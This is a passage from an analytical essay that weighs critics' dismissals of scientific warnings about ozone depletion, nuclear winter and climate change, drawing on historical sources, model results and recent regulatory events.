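Nearly all of this is ordinary dismissal. The science-fiction remark is an accusation that the chemists were making things up, and the KGB remark is a slur on their motives. DuPont even promised, in a 1975 advertisement quoted in the critical case study *Du Pont*, to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they were harming health by depleting ozone. Rowland responded to the demand for proof by saying that the industry also had only a hypothesis, that releasing CFCs was safe, and had no data to support it.

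Lovelock came closer to dismissing the warning as faith. He objected to Molina and Rowland's "missionary" zeal for a ban and asked for a "bit of British caution", as Brooks (2012) recounts in *Sherwood Rowland*. That was a complaint about their manner, but his argument against a ban was about timing. In 1980 he and the writer Michael Allaby argued that the threat was still too uncertain to justify a ban, and that people who kept crying "Wolf!" might go unheard when a threat was real. They did not rule out a later ban, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Spray cans and the perils of environmental dissent*.

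Religious language became prominent only in the 1990s, when the evidence against CFCs was already strong. In his 1992 article for Reason, Ronald Bailey called ozone depletion "the perfect ecological morality play" and his opponents "apocalyptics". His book the following year was subtitled *The False Prophets of Ecological Apocalypse*. Yet most of the article is about measurements, and Bailey concludes that phasing out CFCs makes sense, but not in a hurry. Politicians were more dismissive. At a House hearing in 1995, Representative John Doolittle called for "science, not pseudo-science" and, when a colleague asked which studies he had read, refused to get involved in "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents". This was ordinary dismissal, without the religious language. So was the charge that politics had contaminated the research, which The Scientist's *Ozone Chemistry* describes as the critics'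 usual method. RealClimate lists the stock arguments of the period, none of which involves religion: CFCs are too heavy to rise, the sun is to blame, the science is uncertain, the scientists are Soviet agents, and controls will impoverish the developing world.

The ozone dispute is weak evidence about dismissal as faith, because critics rarely made that charge until late in the dispute and then mixed it with better arguments. It is much better evidence about ordinary dismissal, which had real effects. The notes to The Parrot and the Igloo quote a public relations man involved in the aerosol campaign, who said that without it the ban "would have come a lot sooner". Rowland got almost no invitations to speak at university chemistry departments for nearly a decade. Ozone depletion also appears on a list of 88 alleged false alarms.

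### The shrinking estimates

The critics' best argument was that the forecasts kept changing. In 1976 chemists realized that chlorine monoxide can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which does not harm ozone. Rowland announced, before checking thoroughly, that his estimates had been 20 to 30 per cent too pessimistic. The National Academy of Sciences delayed a forthcoming report, and a London newspaper suggested that the aerosol scare might be over. Two months later Rowland found a mistake in his calculations. The Academy's report was so hedged that the New York Times said it recommended curbing aerosols, while the Washington Post said it opposed a ban.

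The Academy put the most likely eventual ozone loss at about 7 per cent in 1976. It raised the figure to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then lowered it to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The models involved nearly two hundred reactions, and as chemists measured the rates more accurately, most of the corrections happened to reduce the predicted loss. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) noted that a British government report had called such estimates of doubtful significance, which was a fair criticism.

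But a small overall loss could include large changes at different altitudes. In one calculation by Donald Wuebbles of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, ozone fell by 30 per cent in the upper stratosphere and rose by 10 per cent lower down, for a net loss of 2 per cent. The projected loss also depended heavily on future emissions. A draft NASA report in early 1986 projected a loss of 4.9 to 9.4 per cent if emissions stayed at their 1980 level, an assumption Wuebbles called "silly" because production had grown by about 10 per cent in each of the previous three years. The Environmental Protection Agency had projected a 26 per cent loss by 2075 if production grew by 2.5 per cent a year, and up to 60 per cent by the middle of the century if it grew by 4.5 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) reported that many scientists thought the agency's figures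 were too high.

### The hole that no model showed

In May 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped from 300–320 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. (Dobson units measure how much ozone is overhead, and the world average is about 300.) Donald Heath, who ran a NASA satellite instrument that recorded the same drop, had at first thought the instrument was faulty. Rowland said none of the models in use showed such a drop, because "The chemistry's not there."

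Molina and Rowland acknowledged in 1974 that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and that chemists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere. Reactions on particles turned out to drive most of the ozone loss over Antarctica.

In the polar winter, a ring of strong winds traps the air above the continent, and the temperature falls to around −80 °C. That is cold enough for thin clouds of water and nitric acid to form in the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine up there is normally locked in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, neither of which destroys ozone. On the surface of the cloud particles, they react with each other:

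HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas escapes and the nitric acid stays in the cloud. This takes nitrogen out of the air, leaving little nitrogen dioxide to bind the chlorine again. When the sun returns at the end of winter, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which start destroying ozone. The cycle from the 1974 paper hardly works at this altitude, because there are too few loose oxygen atoms. Instead, two molecules of chlorine monoxide join together, sunlight breaks up the pair, and both chlorine atoms go free. Luisa and Mario Molina identified the key step in 1987. Chlorine nitrate, which had seemed to protect the ozone layer in 1976, therefore helped cause the hole.

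Other scientists thought a change in the winds had caused the ozone loss, an idea Rowland mocked as "the tooth fairy theory". Flights by a NASA research plane from southern Chile largely settled the matter. On 23 August 1987, only a few days after the sun returned, James Anderson's instruments found very high levels of chlorine monoxide inside the vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, but about as much ozone inside as outside. By 16 September, chlorine monoxide was still high and about two-thirds of the ozone had gone. Ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high, even across the vortex's ragged edge. Winds could have brought in ozone-poor air, but they would not have produced that much chlorine monoxide.

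### What the Montreal Protocol prevented

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the day of that September flight, before researchers had established the cause of the hole. The treaty required a 50 per cent cut in CFC production by the end of the century. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had already restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, and DuPont had conceded in 1986 that limiting emissions worldwide would be prudent. In March 1988 a panel led by NASA reported that ozone over the United States had fallen by 2.3 per cent since 1969, and by up to 6.2 per cent in winter. DuPont then promised to stop making CFCs, thirteen years after its advertisement. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, which took effect in the main industrial countries at the start of 1996.

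Estimates of the averted harm have to come from models, because no one can observe what would have happened if governments had done nothing. The best known is a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues, in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The polar holes lasted all year, and the summer sunlight that burns skin more than doubled in strength at northern middle latitudes.

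The figure for 2065 is somewhat doubtful because it extends a growth rate for decades, the same error as in the famine forecast, and because people would very likely have banned CFCs long before losing two-thirds of the ozone layer. The figure for 2020 needs a more modest assumption, and this model, unlike those of the early 1980s, included the reactions on polar clouds. A 2015 review cited in The Parrot and the Igloo estimated that without the treaty, skin cancer would have been 14 per cent more common worldwide by 2030, affecting about two million more people.

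The atmosphere has since responded roughly as the theory implies. Methylchloroform, a solvent that lasts only about five years in the air, peaked in 1992 and then declined quickly, while the long-lived CFCs leveled off. In January 2023 a UN-backed panel announced that the ozone layer was on track to recover within about four decades (Wilson and Vasich, 2023, *How UCI saved the ozone layer*). The panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In a 2025 Nature paper, Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues found, with 95 per cent confidence, the pattern of Antarctic recovery that falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals should produce.

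### Sunburn, volcanoes and blind rabbits

Critics were right that ozone loss did not cause the rise in skin cancer already observed. The dermatologist Frederick Urbach told Bailey that rates had climbed because people were spending more time outdoors, and that the common forms of skin cancer kill fewer than 1 per cent of patients. Bailey added that losing 5 per cent of the ozone would expose an American to about as much extra ultraviolet light as moving 60 miles south. This comparison slightly understates the effect. By his own figures, Minnesota gets half the ultraviolet light of Georgia and Florida, which works out at an increase of 4 or 5 per cent for every 60 miles, while the usual estimates for a 5 per cent ozone loss run from 5 to 10 per cent. The comparison is still a useful corrective to talk of catastrophe from small losses, but a small risk to each person can add up across a population.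 The Academy estimated in 1982 that each 1 per cent loss of ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

Ultraviolet readings at eight American sites also fell by 8 per cent between 1974 and 1985, when thinner ozone should have raised them. Masters accepts that readings fell in some cities and blames haze from air pollution. The effect was obvious where the air was clean and the ozone loss was large. At Palmer Station in Antarctica, the ultraviolet light on one October day in 1993 was 25 per cent stronger than on San Diego's worst day that year.

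The argument about natural chlorine is weaker. At a scientific meeting before the 1992 Rio summit, a Brazilian meteorologist said that any ozone loss came from sea spray and volcanoes. The sea releases far more chlorine than industry ever did, but as salt and hydrogen chloride, which dissolve in rain before reaching the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo added no significant hydrogen chloride to the stratosphere. It thinned the ozone layer by supplying droplets on which chlorine already there could react, much as it does on polar clouds. CFCs do reach the stratosphere, as balloon samples showed in 1975, and they disappear at the heights Molina and Rowland had calculated.

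Some critics also claimed that the ozone hole was not new. In 1956 G. M. B. Dobson, who invented the standard ozone instrument, had found surprisingly little ozone over Halley Bay, about 150 units less than in the Arctic at the same season. That level was normal for Antarctica, but Bailey misreported it as only 150 units.

Environmentalists and officials also made mistakes. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere that spring, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 to speed up the phase-out, but no such hole appeared. Al Gore repeated stories of blind rabbits and salmon in Patagonia, where researchers later traced blindness in sheep to a local infection. Opponents of the ban issued warnings that were also wrong. DuPont warned that it could cost the United States more than $135 billion, but in 1997 a group of industry experts estimated the cost for all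 industrialized countries at about $40 billion. Bailey thought many people would probably go hungry for lack of cheap refrigeration, but refrigerators using other coolants continued to spread through poor countries.

The verdicts are on the dismissal, scored against what Molina and Rowland forecast.

| Claim | CFCs and the ozone layer |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | CFCs release chlorine that destroys ozone. Dismissal wrong |
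| Size | A tenth or more of the ozone layer disappears. Dismissal wrong |
| Timing | Within about 50 years of 1974. Dismissal wrong |
| Without action | Losses grow with emissions and long outlast them. Dismissal wrong |

The verdicts on size and timing rest on the simulation for 2020, and they make Rowland's forecast look somewhat better than it was. His number was reasonable, but it came from a model that lacked the most destructive reactions and assumed faster growth in production. He did not foresee that the first dramatic loss would come over Antarctica, or within about a decade.

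Not every ozone forecast was as good. Michael McElroy of Harvard predicted a 10 per cent loss within 15 years if CFC use continued at its existing rate, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). CFC use did stay roughly level, because growth in other uses nearly made up for the decline in spray cans, but by the late 1980s the average ozone loss over the United States was only a few per cent. Anyone who rejected McElroy's date was right. Critics were also right that the forecasts of the time were unreliable, but many took this as a reason to expect little harm, when the harm could just as easily have been worse than the models predicted.

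## Has nuclear winter been refuted?

Nobody has refuted nuclear winter, though its most extreme version has lost most of its support. The forecast is that smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests even in countries that weren't bombed. Since the 1980s, climate models have consistently predicted that enough soot in the stratosphere would chill the planet. Researchers disagree about how much soot would get there, and their estimates for the same war differ by a factor of about 25.

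### From burning cities to failed harvests

The forecast depends on five steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities alight, both through the flash of heat and through broken gas lines and wrecked buildings.
2. The fires give off soot, which absorbs sunlight.
3. Hot air carries the soot upward. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most smoke out within about a week. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so particles there last for a year or more, and soot warms the air around it and climbs higher still.
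4. The soot spreads around the hemisphere and dims the sun, and the ground cools.
5. Crops fail.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, breaks the second step into a product of four terms:

smoke = area burned × fuel per unit area × share of the fuel that burns × smoke per unit of fuel burned

Errors in these terms multiply too. If each could be half or twice the best estimate, the total could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the best estimate to sixteen times it. Published values for a single term do differ this much. The original 1983 paper assumed that 19 per cent of the fuel in a burning city would be consumed, while a National Research Council study soon afterwards assumed 75 per cent. Crichton's complaint about multiplied unknowns is therefore partly justified here.

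### The 1983 paper

The forecast appeared in Science on 23 December 1983, in a paper known as TTAPS after its authors: Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Paul Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out a year earlier that fires after a nuclear war could darken the sky for months. Turco realized that the loss of sunlight would also cool the Earth's surface.

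*Nuclear Winter*, a hostile but detailed 1985 article in Reason by the physician Howard Maccabee, lays out the paper's assumptions. In the baseline war, 10,400 explosions release 5,000 megatons (the equivalent of 5 billion tons of TNT), about a fifth of it over cities and industry. The fires produce 225 million tons of smoke. One urban fire in twenty becomes a firestorm, which is so intense that it sucks in air from all sides and sends smoke as high as 19 kilometers.

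Turco and colleagues calculated the cooling with a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. Conditions vary only with height, so the model has no winds or coastlines, and the smoke covers the whole hemisphere evenly from the first day. In the baseline war, the land cools to −23 °C after three weeks and stays below freezing for three months. A 100-megaton war fought entirely over cities has a fiftieth of the explosive power but still brings two months of freezing temperatures, because most of the cold comes from burning cities. This smaller war has half as many explosions over cities as the baseline, and Turco and colleagues assumed that these cities held more fuel.

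Maccabee was right to call the even cloud a worst case. The light that gets through falls exponentially with the amount of soot in its path. If an even layer lets through 2 per cent of the sunlight, the same soot gathered over half the area lets through about 50 per cent. He also complained that the model left out the oceans, which would keep warming the air. Turco and colleagues had conceded this, and estimated that the oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent inland and 70 per cent near coasts.

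His comparison with a volcano was weaker. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 put about 200 million tons of particles into the stratosphere, close to the TTAPS figure for smoke, and the Northern Hemisphere cooled by only 0.4 to 0.7 °C. But volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it. And even that slight cooling ruined harvests in much of Europe and New England in 1816.

### Prophets and propagandizers

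Maccabee's article also contains some of the plainest religious language in the dispute. He calls Sagan the "leading prophet" of an "apocalyptic idea" and places his warning in a line of false alarms from Carson through Ehrlich and the Club of Rome. But his argument depends little on the label. It is mostly about smoke, rain and military targeting, and he wanted more research.

Seitz (1986), in the Wall Street Journal article *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, relied more heavily on the label. He wrote, "The end of the world isn't what it used to be," and dismissed the theory along with the "Population Bomb". The famine Ehrlich predicted had not happened, but that is very little evidence about how soot affects the climate.

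Other critics dismissed nuclear winter on more ordinary grounds. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post attacking the theory, says that some people regarded Sagan's talk of human extinction as "an exercise in mythology", but the scientists it quotes complained about honesty. George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter the worst "misrepresentation of science to the public" in his memory. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel said the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that the physicist Edward Teller, a founder of the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but he said that nobody knew enough to be sure.

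Much of the anger was about publicity. Sagan described the findings in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October 1983, nearly eight weeks before the paper came out in Science. The organizers of a Washington conference on the subject had hired a public relations agency that April, and the campaign cost $100,000. Maccabee thought the arrangement was more like stock-market manipulation than honest inquiry. About a hundred scientists had reviewed the work at a closed meeting that spring, but outsiders still couldn't check the result when millions of newspaper readers saw it.

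The publicity also made the result sound more certain than it was. Ehrlich told the Washington conference that after a full-scale war "odds are you can kiss the Northern Hemisphere good-bye", and that there was no need to wait for more research. Sagan treated the National Research Council's December 1984 study as an endorsement, but Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the panel, wrote to the New York Times that the study had stressed "the very large uncertainties plaguing all calculations of this phenomenon".

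Sagan (1983) wrote in Foreign Affairs that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than other claims do. Seitz quoted the sentence at the top of his article, and the criticism was fair, because a one-dimensional model was enough to justify an urgent research program but not to announce that humans might go extinct.

Both sides also took the science as support for what they already wanted. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) report in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* that Sagan called for cutting the world's arsenals below a threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads. President Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of missile defense, and Maccabee thought it strengthened the case for newer and more accurate weapons.

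### Better models, less cold

Within three years researchers were running three-dimensional models, which include winds, oceans and some of the rain that washes smoke out. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research reported an average July cooling of about 12 °C over land in the northern middle latitudes, roughly a third of the TTAPS drop. They wrote in Foreign Affairs that the theory's global apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability". People began to call the milder forecast "nuclear autumn". Cooling of 12 °C in July would still destroy most of a grain harvest, and Thompson and Schneider thought the danger remained.

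Scouras and colleagues reviewed the literature for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and found that many later Cold War studies predicted less drastic effects than TTAPS, but that most still predicted significant global effects. In the early 1990s, improved models gave an average cooling over land of 10 to 20 °C. Research then nearly stopped until 2007.

Some critics exaggerate how far estimates of the cooling have fallen. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* contrasts a recent "single-digit" cooling, from climatologist Alan Robock's work, with the original figure of about −25 °C. But the recent figure is an average over the whole planet, including the oceans, while the original is for continents. In the 2007 simulation of a large war by Robock and two colleagues, the global average falls by 7 to 8 °C, but much of North America cools by more than 20 °C and much of Eurasia by more than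 30 °C. The cold also lasts for years, because in the newer model the sun lifts the soot far above the weather.

### What Kuwait tested

In January 1991, as war approached, Iraq threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, who debated Sagan on television, expected the smoke to stay low and rain out within days. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and crews put out the last fires in November.

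Singer was right. The smoke blotted out most of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf and cooled the region by several degrees, but Asia's harvests did not suffer. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who flew instruments through the plumes, said this was because the fires produced fewer particles than expected and the smoke was less black, did not rise high, and did not stay in the air for long. They measured about 3,400 tons of soot a day. At that rate the fires would have produced less than a million tons in nine months, even if none had been put out early. Sagan later admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

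The critics were right about Kuwait, where Sagan made a definite forecast that failed. The failure also showed that at least one leading advocate of nuclear winter overestimated how easily smoke rises. But it did not test the main theory, because the wells burned separately and never merged into a single column of rising air, as fires in a burning city can.

The city fires of the Second World War did not test the nuclear winter theory either. In an international study in the 1980s, SCOPE, a scientific committee on environmental problems, pointed out that those fires were few and spread over many months, so little smoke built up. A major nuclear war could start thousands of fires at once.

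More recent evidence favors the theory. Smoke from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, and the sun's heat then lifted it from 14 to 30 kilometers in about two months. Maccabee had thought it "highly unlikely" that smoke would reach the stratosphere. The National Academies estimate that roughly a quarter of the particles from those fires did, with a margin of error nearly as large as the estimate. Forest smoke is a poor proxy for city smoke, though, because soot made up only about 2.5 per cent of the Australian particles and darker smoke rises faster.

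### Smaller wars and a larger famine

Research revived in 2007, when Toon, Robock and colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed the war would put 5 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found that the world would cool by an average of 1.25 °C for several years and get 10 per cent less rain.

Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues turned such figures into deaths in a 2022 paper in Nature Food. They fed six amounts of soot into a climate model, passed the resulting weather to models of crops and fisheries, and counted how many people the remaining food could not support. Three of the six cases show the range:

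| War | Soot, million tons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 warheads | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

If these figures are even roughly right, most of the victims of a nuclear war would live in countries that took no part in it. But Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop, and they made little allowance for farmers switching crops. More importantly, they took the amount of soot as an input and did not simulate any fires, so their results can't be used to determine whether 5 million or 150 million tons would reach the upper atmosphere.

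The soot figures come from earlier work by Toon and colleagues. According to Scouras and colleagues, Toon's group assumed that each explosion burns 13 square kilometers, as at Hiroshima, and estimated the fuel there from the number of residents. Their baseline was 11 tons per person. A later survey of Washington, DC, which the National Academies cite, found 3 to 38 tons, depending on the kind of neighborhood.

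### Would the soot rise?

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, simulated in detail the fires from the same war between India and Pakistan. The fires gave off about 3.7 million tons of soot, not far short of the earlier estimate, but only about 0.2 million tons rose above 12 kilometers. The simulated climate barely changed, and they wrote that "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect."

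Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that Reisner's team had based its simulated fire on a suburb of Atlanta, which has far less to burn per hectare than the middle of an Indian or Pakistani city, and that a weaker fire does not send its smoke as high. A third group, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to settle the matter in 2020 by varying the fuel. Low-intensity fires, with plumes of 2 to 4 kilometers, had a negligible effect on the climate, and the effect grew as the fires became more intense. The Livermore group found more cooling than Reisner's team had, but the cooling faded sooner than in the studies by Robock's colleagues.

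The answer therefore depends heavily on whether a bombed city becomes a firestorm. The usual criteria, which the National Academies list, are at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square meter, half of the buildings burning at once, light winds, and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometers. Hamburg had roughly 150 kilograms per square meter when it burned in 1943. The minimum comes from Hiroshima, which had about 39. Historians of fire generally agree that Hiroshima had a firestorm, though Maccabee wrote that it did not. One inventory put the average for American cities at 14 to 21, which would favor Los Alamos, though industrial districts have about 44. The Academies add that many climate studies assume every explosion starts a mass fire, which they consider unlikely. However, Toon and colleagues argue that a conflagration, which spreads with the wind, could send smoke about as high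 as a firestorm.

Ross, a historian, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross attributes this largely to the laboratories' interest in keeping a first strike credible. That may explain which questions each group asks, but Teller used the same kind of argument against Sagan, and it can't establish how high smoke rises. The Livermore result also fits the pattern badly, since it came from a weapons laboratory and fell between the two groups' findings.

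### The National Academies report

The National Academies published their review on 25 June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout, and did not estimate how cold any particular war would make the world.

The National Academies judged the ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust". Given a quantity of soot at a certain height, the models can predict fairly reliably how sunlight and temperature would change. The National Academies had much less confidence in the steps before the simulation (how leaders would use their weapons, what would burn, and how much soot would rise) and after it (how crops and societies would cope with sudden cold). These uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next.

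The committee also thought that many studies had assumed too large a war. It suggested that future work examine cases with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and considered it more plausible that a country would use about half of its stockpile than all of it. It noted that some simulations treat the smoke in the stratosphere as pure black carbon, which makes it rise faster and last longer than mixed smoke would. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the emphasis at the launch was on the "realm of possible outcomes" instead of extreme cases. But the report also says that the available evidence points to substantial drops in temperature after even a regional war.

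Most of the measurements it asked for are unglamorous:

- maps of how much combustible material cities contain, and of what kind
- field measurements of what urban and suburban fires emit, especially the ratio of black carbon to other carbon
- observations of smoke plumes, to check models that simulate the fire and the air above it together
- experiments on how crops and ecosystems respond to abrupt cooling, since most existing research is about slow warming

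It also recommended that several groups run their models on identical scenarios, as climate scientists have done for decades, so that researchers can trace differences in the results to a cause.

### A forecast nobody wants to test

Nuclear winter is a conditional forecast, and it remains untested after forty years without a nuclear war. The ozone dispute ended because companies were already releasing CFCs and chemists could sample the affected air from aircraft. The fires used as substitutes for a nuclear war all differ from one in some important way. The wartime fires were too few, the Kuwaiti smoke stayed too low, and the Australian smoke contained too little soot. Maccabee suggested exploding a few bombs near a forest or a simulated city, in cooperation with the Soviet Union, but nobody took up the proposal.

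Still, the question has stayed open longer than it needed to. Researchers can measure how much burnable material a city block contains and how black its smoke is without a war. Scouras and colleagues attribute the long gap in research mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to the mixing of science with politics and the lack of practical policy solutions. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, but it will lack the same data unless someone collects them first.

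The table scores the dismissal separately for the 1983 warning and for the later famine studies.

| Claim | Nuclear winter, 1983 | Famine, from 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Soot from fires reaches the stratosphere and cools the ground. Dismissal wrong | Sudden cooling ruins harvests far from the war. Dismissal wrong |
| Size | Continents freeze after wars as small as 100 megatons, and humanity may die out. Dismissal partly right | Between 255 million and 5.3 billion people starve. Undecided |
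| Timing | The cold arrives within weeks and lasts for months. Undecided | Food runs short within two years. Undecided |
| Without action | Any large nuclear war brings on the winter. Undecided | Even a regional war brings famine. Undecided |

The critics were partly right about the size of the effect, because three-dimensional models reduced the cooling predicted from a given amount of smoke and no later study has supported predictions of extinction. They were wrong when they treated the whole idea as refuted, as Seitz did in 1986.

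Sagan's side also cannot claim that its warnings averted harm. The American and Russian arsenals have shrunk so much since 1983 that the baseline war in TTAPS could not be fought today. Some nuclear winter researchers have suggested that their work helped bring about these reductions, but Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that it did.

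## Have the climate warnings held up?

Scientific projections of warming have held up well, but the best-known dated predictions of imminent disaster have not, and several of those relied on inaccurate accounts of the research. The critics have a better case on how much harm the warming will do. People have been testing the warming forecast since the first projections appeared in 1970 by adding more carbon dioxide to the air every year, whereas nuclear winter has never had a real test.

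### "The climate change religion"

Critics dismiss warnings as faith more often in this dispute than in any of the earlier ones. Crichton's speeches were an early example, and politicians soon made the same charge. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma told the Senate in January 2005 that man-made global warming was "an article of religious faith". In 2015 Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at MIT, compared believers to a cult that grows more fanatical as its mythology falls apart. In London in 2017 the former Australian prime minister Tony Abbott likened climate policy to killing goats to appease the volcano gods.

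The physicist Freeman Dyson used similar language in the New York Review of Books in 2008, but less dismissively. He wrote that environmentalism had replaced socialism as "the leading secular religion", but added that its ethics were fundamentally sound. Dyson distrusted climate models, but for technical reasons involving clouds, soil and vegetation.

Lindzen also argued on scientific grounds that clouds would offset most of the warming, so doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would heat the planet by about 1 °C or less. Carbon dioxide has risen by only about half since preindustrial times, and the long-term warming is already 1.4 to 1.5 °C. Other gases caused some of that, but pollution particles that reflect sunlight have cancelled some of the warming, so Lindzen's figure now looks much too low.

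On 12 March 2025, Lee Zeldin, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the official in charge of regulating American greenhouse gas emissions, announced 31 deregulatory actions. The press release from EPA (2025) quotes him as saying, "We are driving a dagger straight into the heart of the climate change religion". He used nearly the same words in a Wall Street Journal essay, which PBS's *EPA head announces sweeping plan to revoke dozens of environmental regulations* (2025) quotes. American religious leaders reacted with confusion, sadness and anger, according to Inside Climate News' *Faith Leaders Push Back After EPA Head Disparages Climate Action as ‘Religion’*.

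One of the 31 actions was to reconsider the endangerment finding, the agency's 2009 determination that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. OPB's *Trump’s EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change* (2026) explains that nearly all federal climate rules under the Clean Air Act rested on it. The agency revoked the finding on 12 February 2026. E&E News' *EPA repeals endangerment finding* quotes Zeldin as calling it the "holy grail of the climate change religion", while OPB quotes him as saying "the Holy Grail of federal regulatory overreach", and he may well have said both.

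The EPA did not try to show in its final rule that the science was wrong. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the July 2025 draft had relied heavily on a review by five contrarian scientists the energy secretary had picked. The National Academies responded with a 135-page report concluding that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. The agency then dropped the review and called the repeal "a matter of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis". It mainly argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, and that emissions from any one American sector are too small a share of the world's to justify regulation.

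Zeldin later told the Heartland Institute, a think tank that rejects mainstream climate science, to "celebrate vindication", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *EPA chief tells climate skeptics to celebrate rule repeal*. But the repeal doesn't address the scientific question, so it isn't evidence that the skeptics were right.

The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026 (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*), and states, health groups and industry groups have challenged it in court. Eighteen young people filed their own petition, which cites the Religious Freedom Restoration Act among other laws, according to the timeline kept by Harvard EELP, an environmental law program. On 5 October the court refused their request to suspend the repeal while the case continues, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The agency also repealed most of its carbon limits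 for power plants in September. No court has reached a final decision on either repeal (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*).

### How to test a projection

A climate projection combines a forecast of what people will emit with a calculation of how the climate will respond. The economist Ross McKitrick, a critic of climate models, also separates the two, noting that the emission forecasts come from socioeconomic projections outside the climate model (McKitrick 2020). A projection can therefore be wrong because the physics is wrong, or because people burned more or less coal than the modelers expected.

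The simplest test compares the projected temperature with the measured one. A second test corrects for emissions by using radiative forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square meter, caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts. The warming per doubling that a projection implies is therefore

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

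Suppose a model projects 0.6 °C of warming while forcing rises by 1.2 watts per square metre, which implies 1.85 °C of warming per doubling of CO2. If forcing actually rises by 0.8 watts per square metre and the world warms by 0.4 °C, the real response is also 1.85 °C per doubling. The model's physics was right, but its temperature forecast was 50 per cent too high because it assumed higher emissions than occurred.

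*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) applied both tests to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Each comparison started in the year of publication, so nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the data. On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four projected too much warming and three too little. After the correction for forcing, 14 were consistent.

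A projection counts as "consistent" if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation includes zero. This is a fairly lenient standard, because a short or noisy record makes it easy to meet. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no warming. The average score was 0.69 on both tests.

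The most famous projection did worse than average on temperature. James Hansen of NASA presented three scenarios to the US Senate in 1988, and the one he called the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Critics were right about the overestimate, but Hansen had also assumed that forcing would grow 27 per cent faster than it did, mostly because he expected more methane and more CFCs and related gases, some of which the Montreal Protocol later restricted. After adjusting for that, his model was about a fifth too sensitive (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Some of the criticism was less fair. When the climatologist Patrick Michaels testified to Congress in 1998, he compared the measured warming with only Hansen's highest scenario, which Hansen had said must eventually be on the high side of reality.

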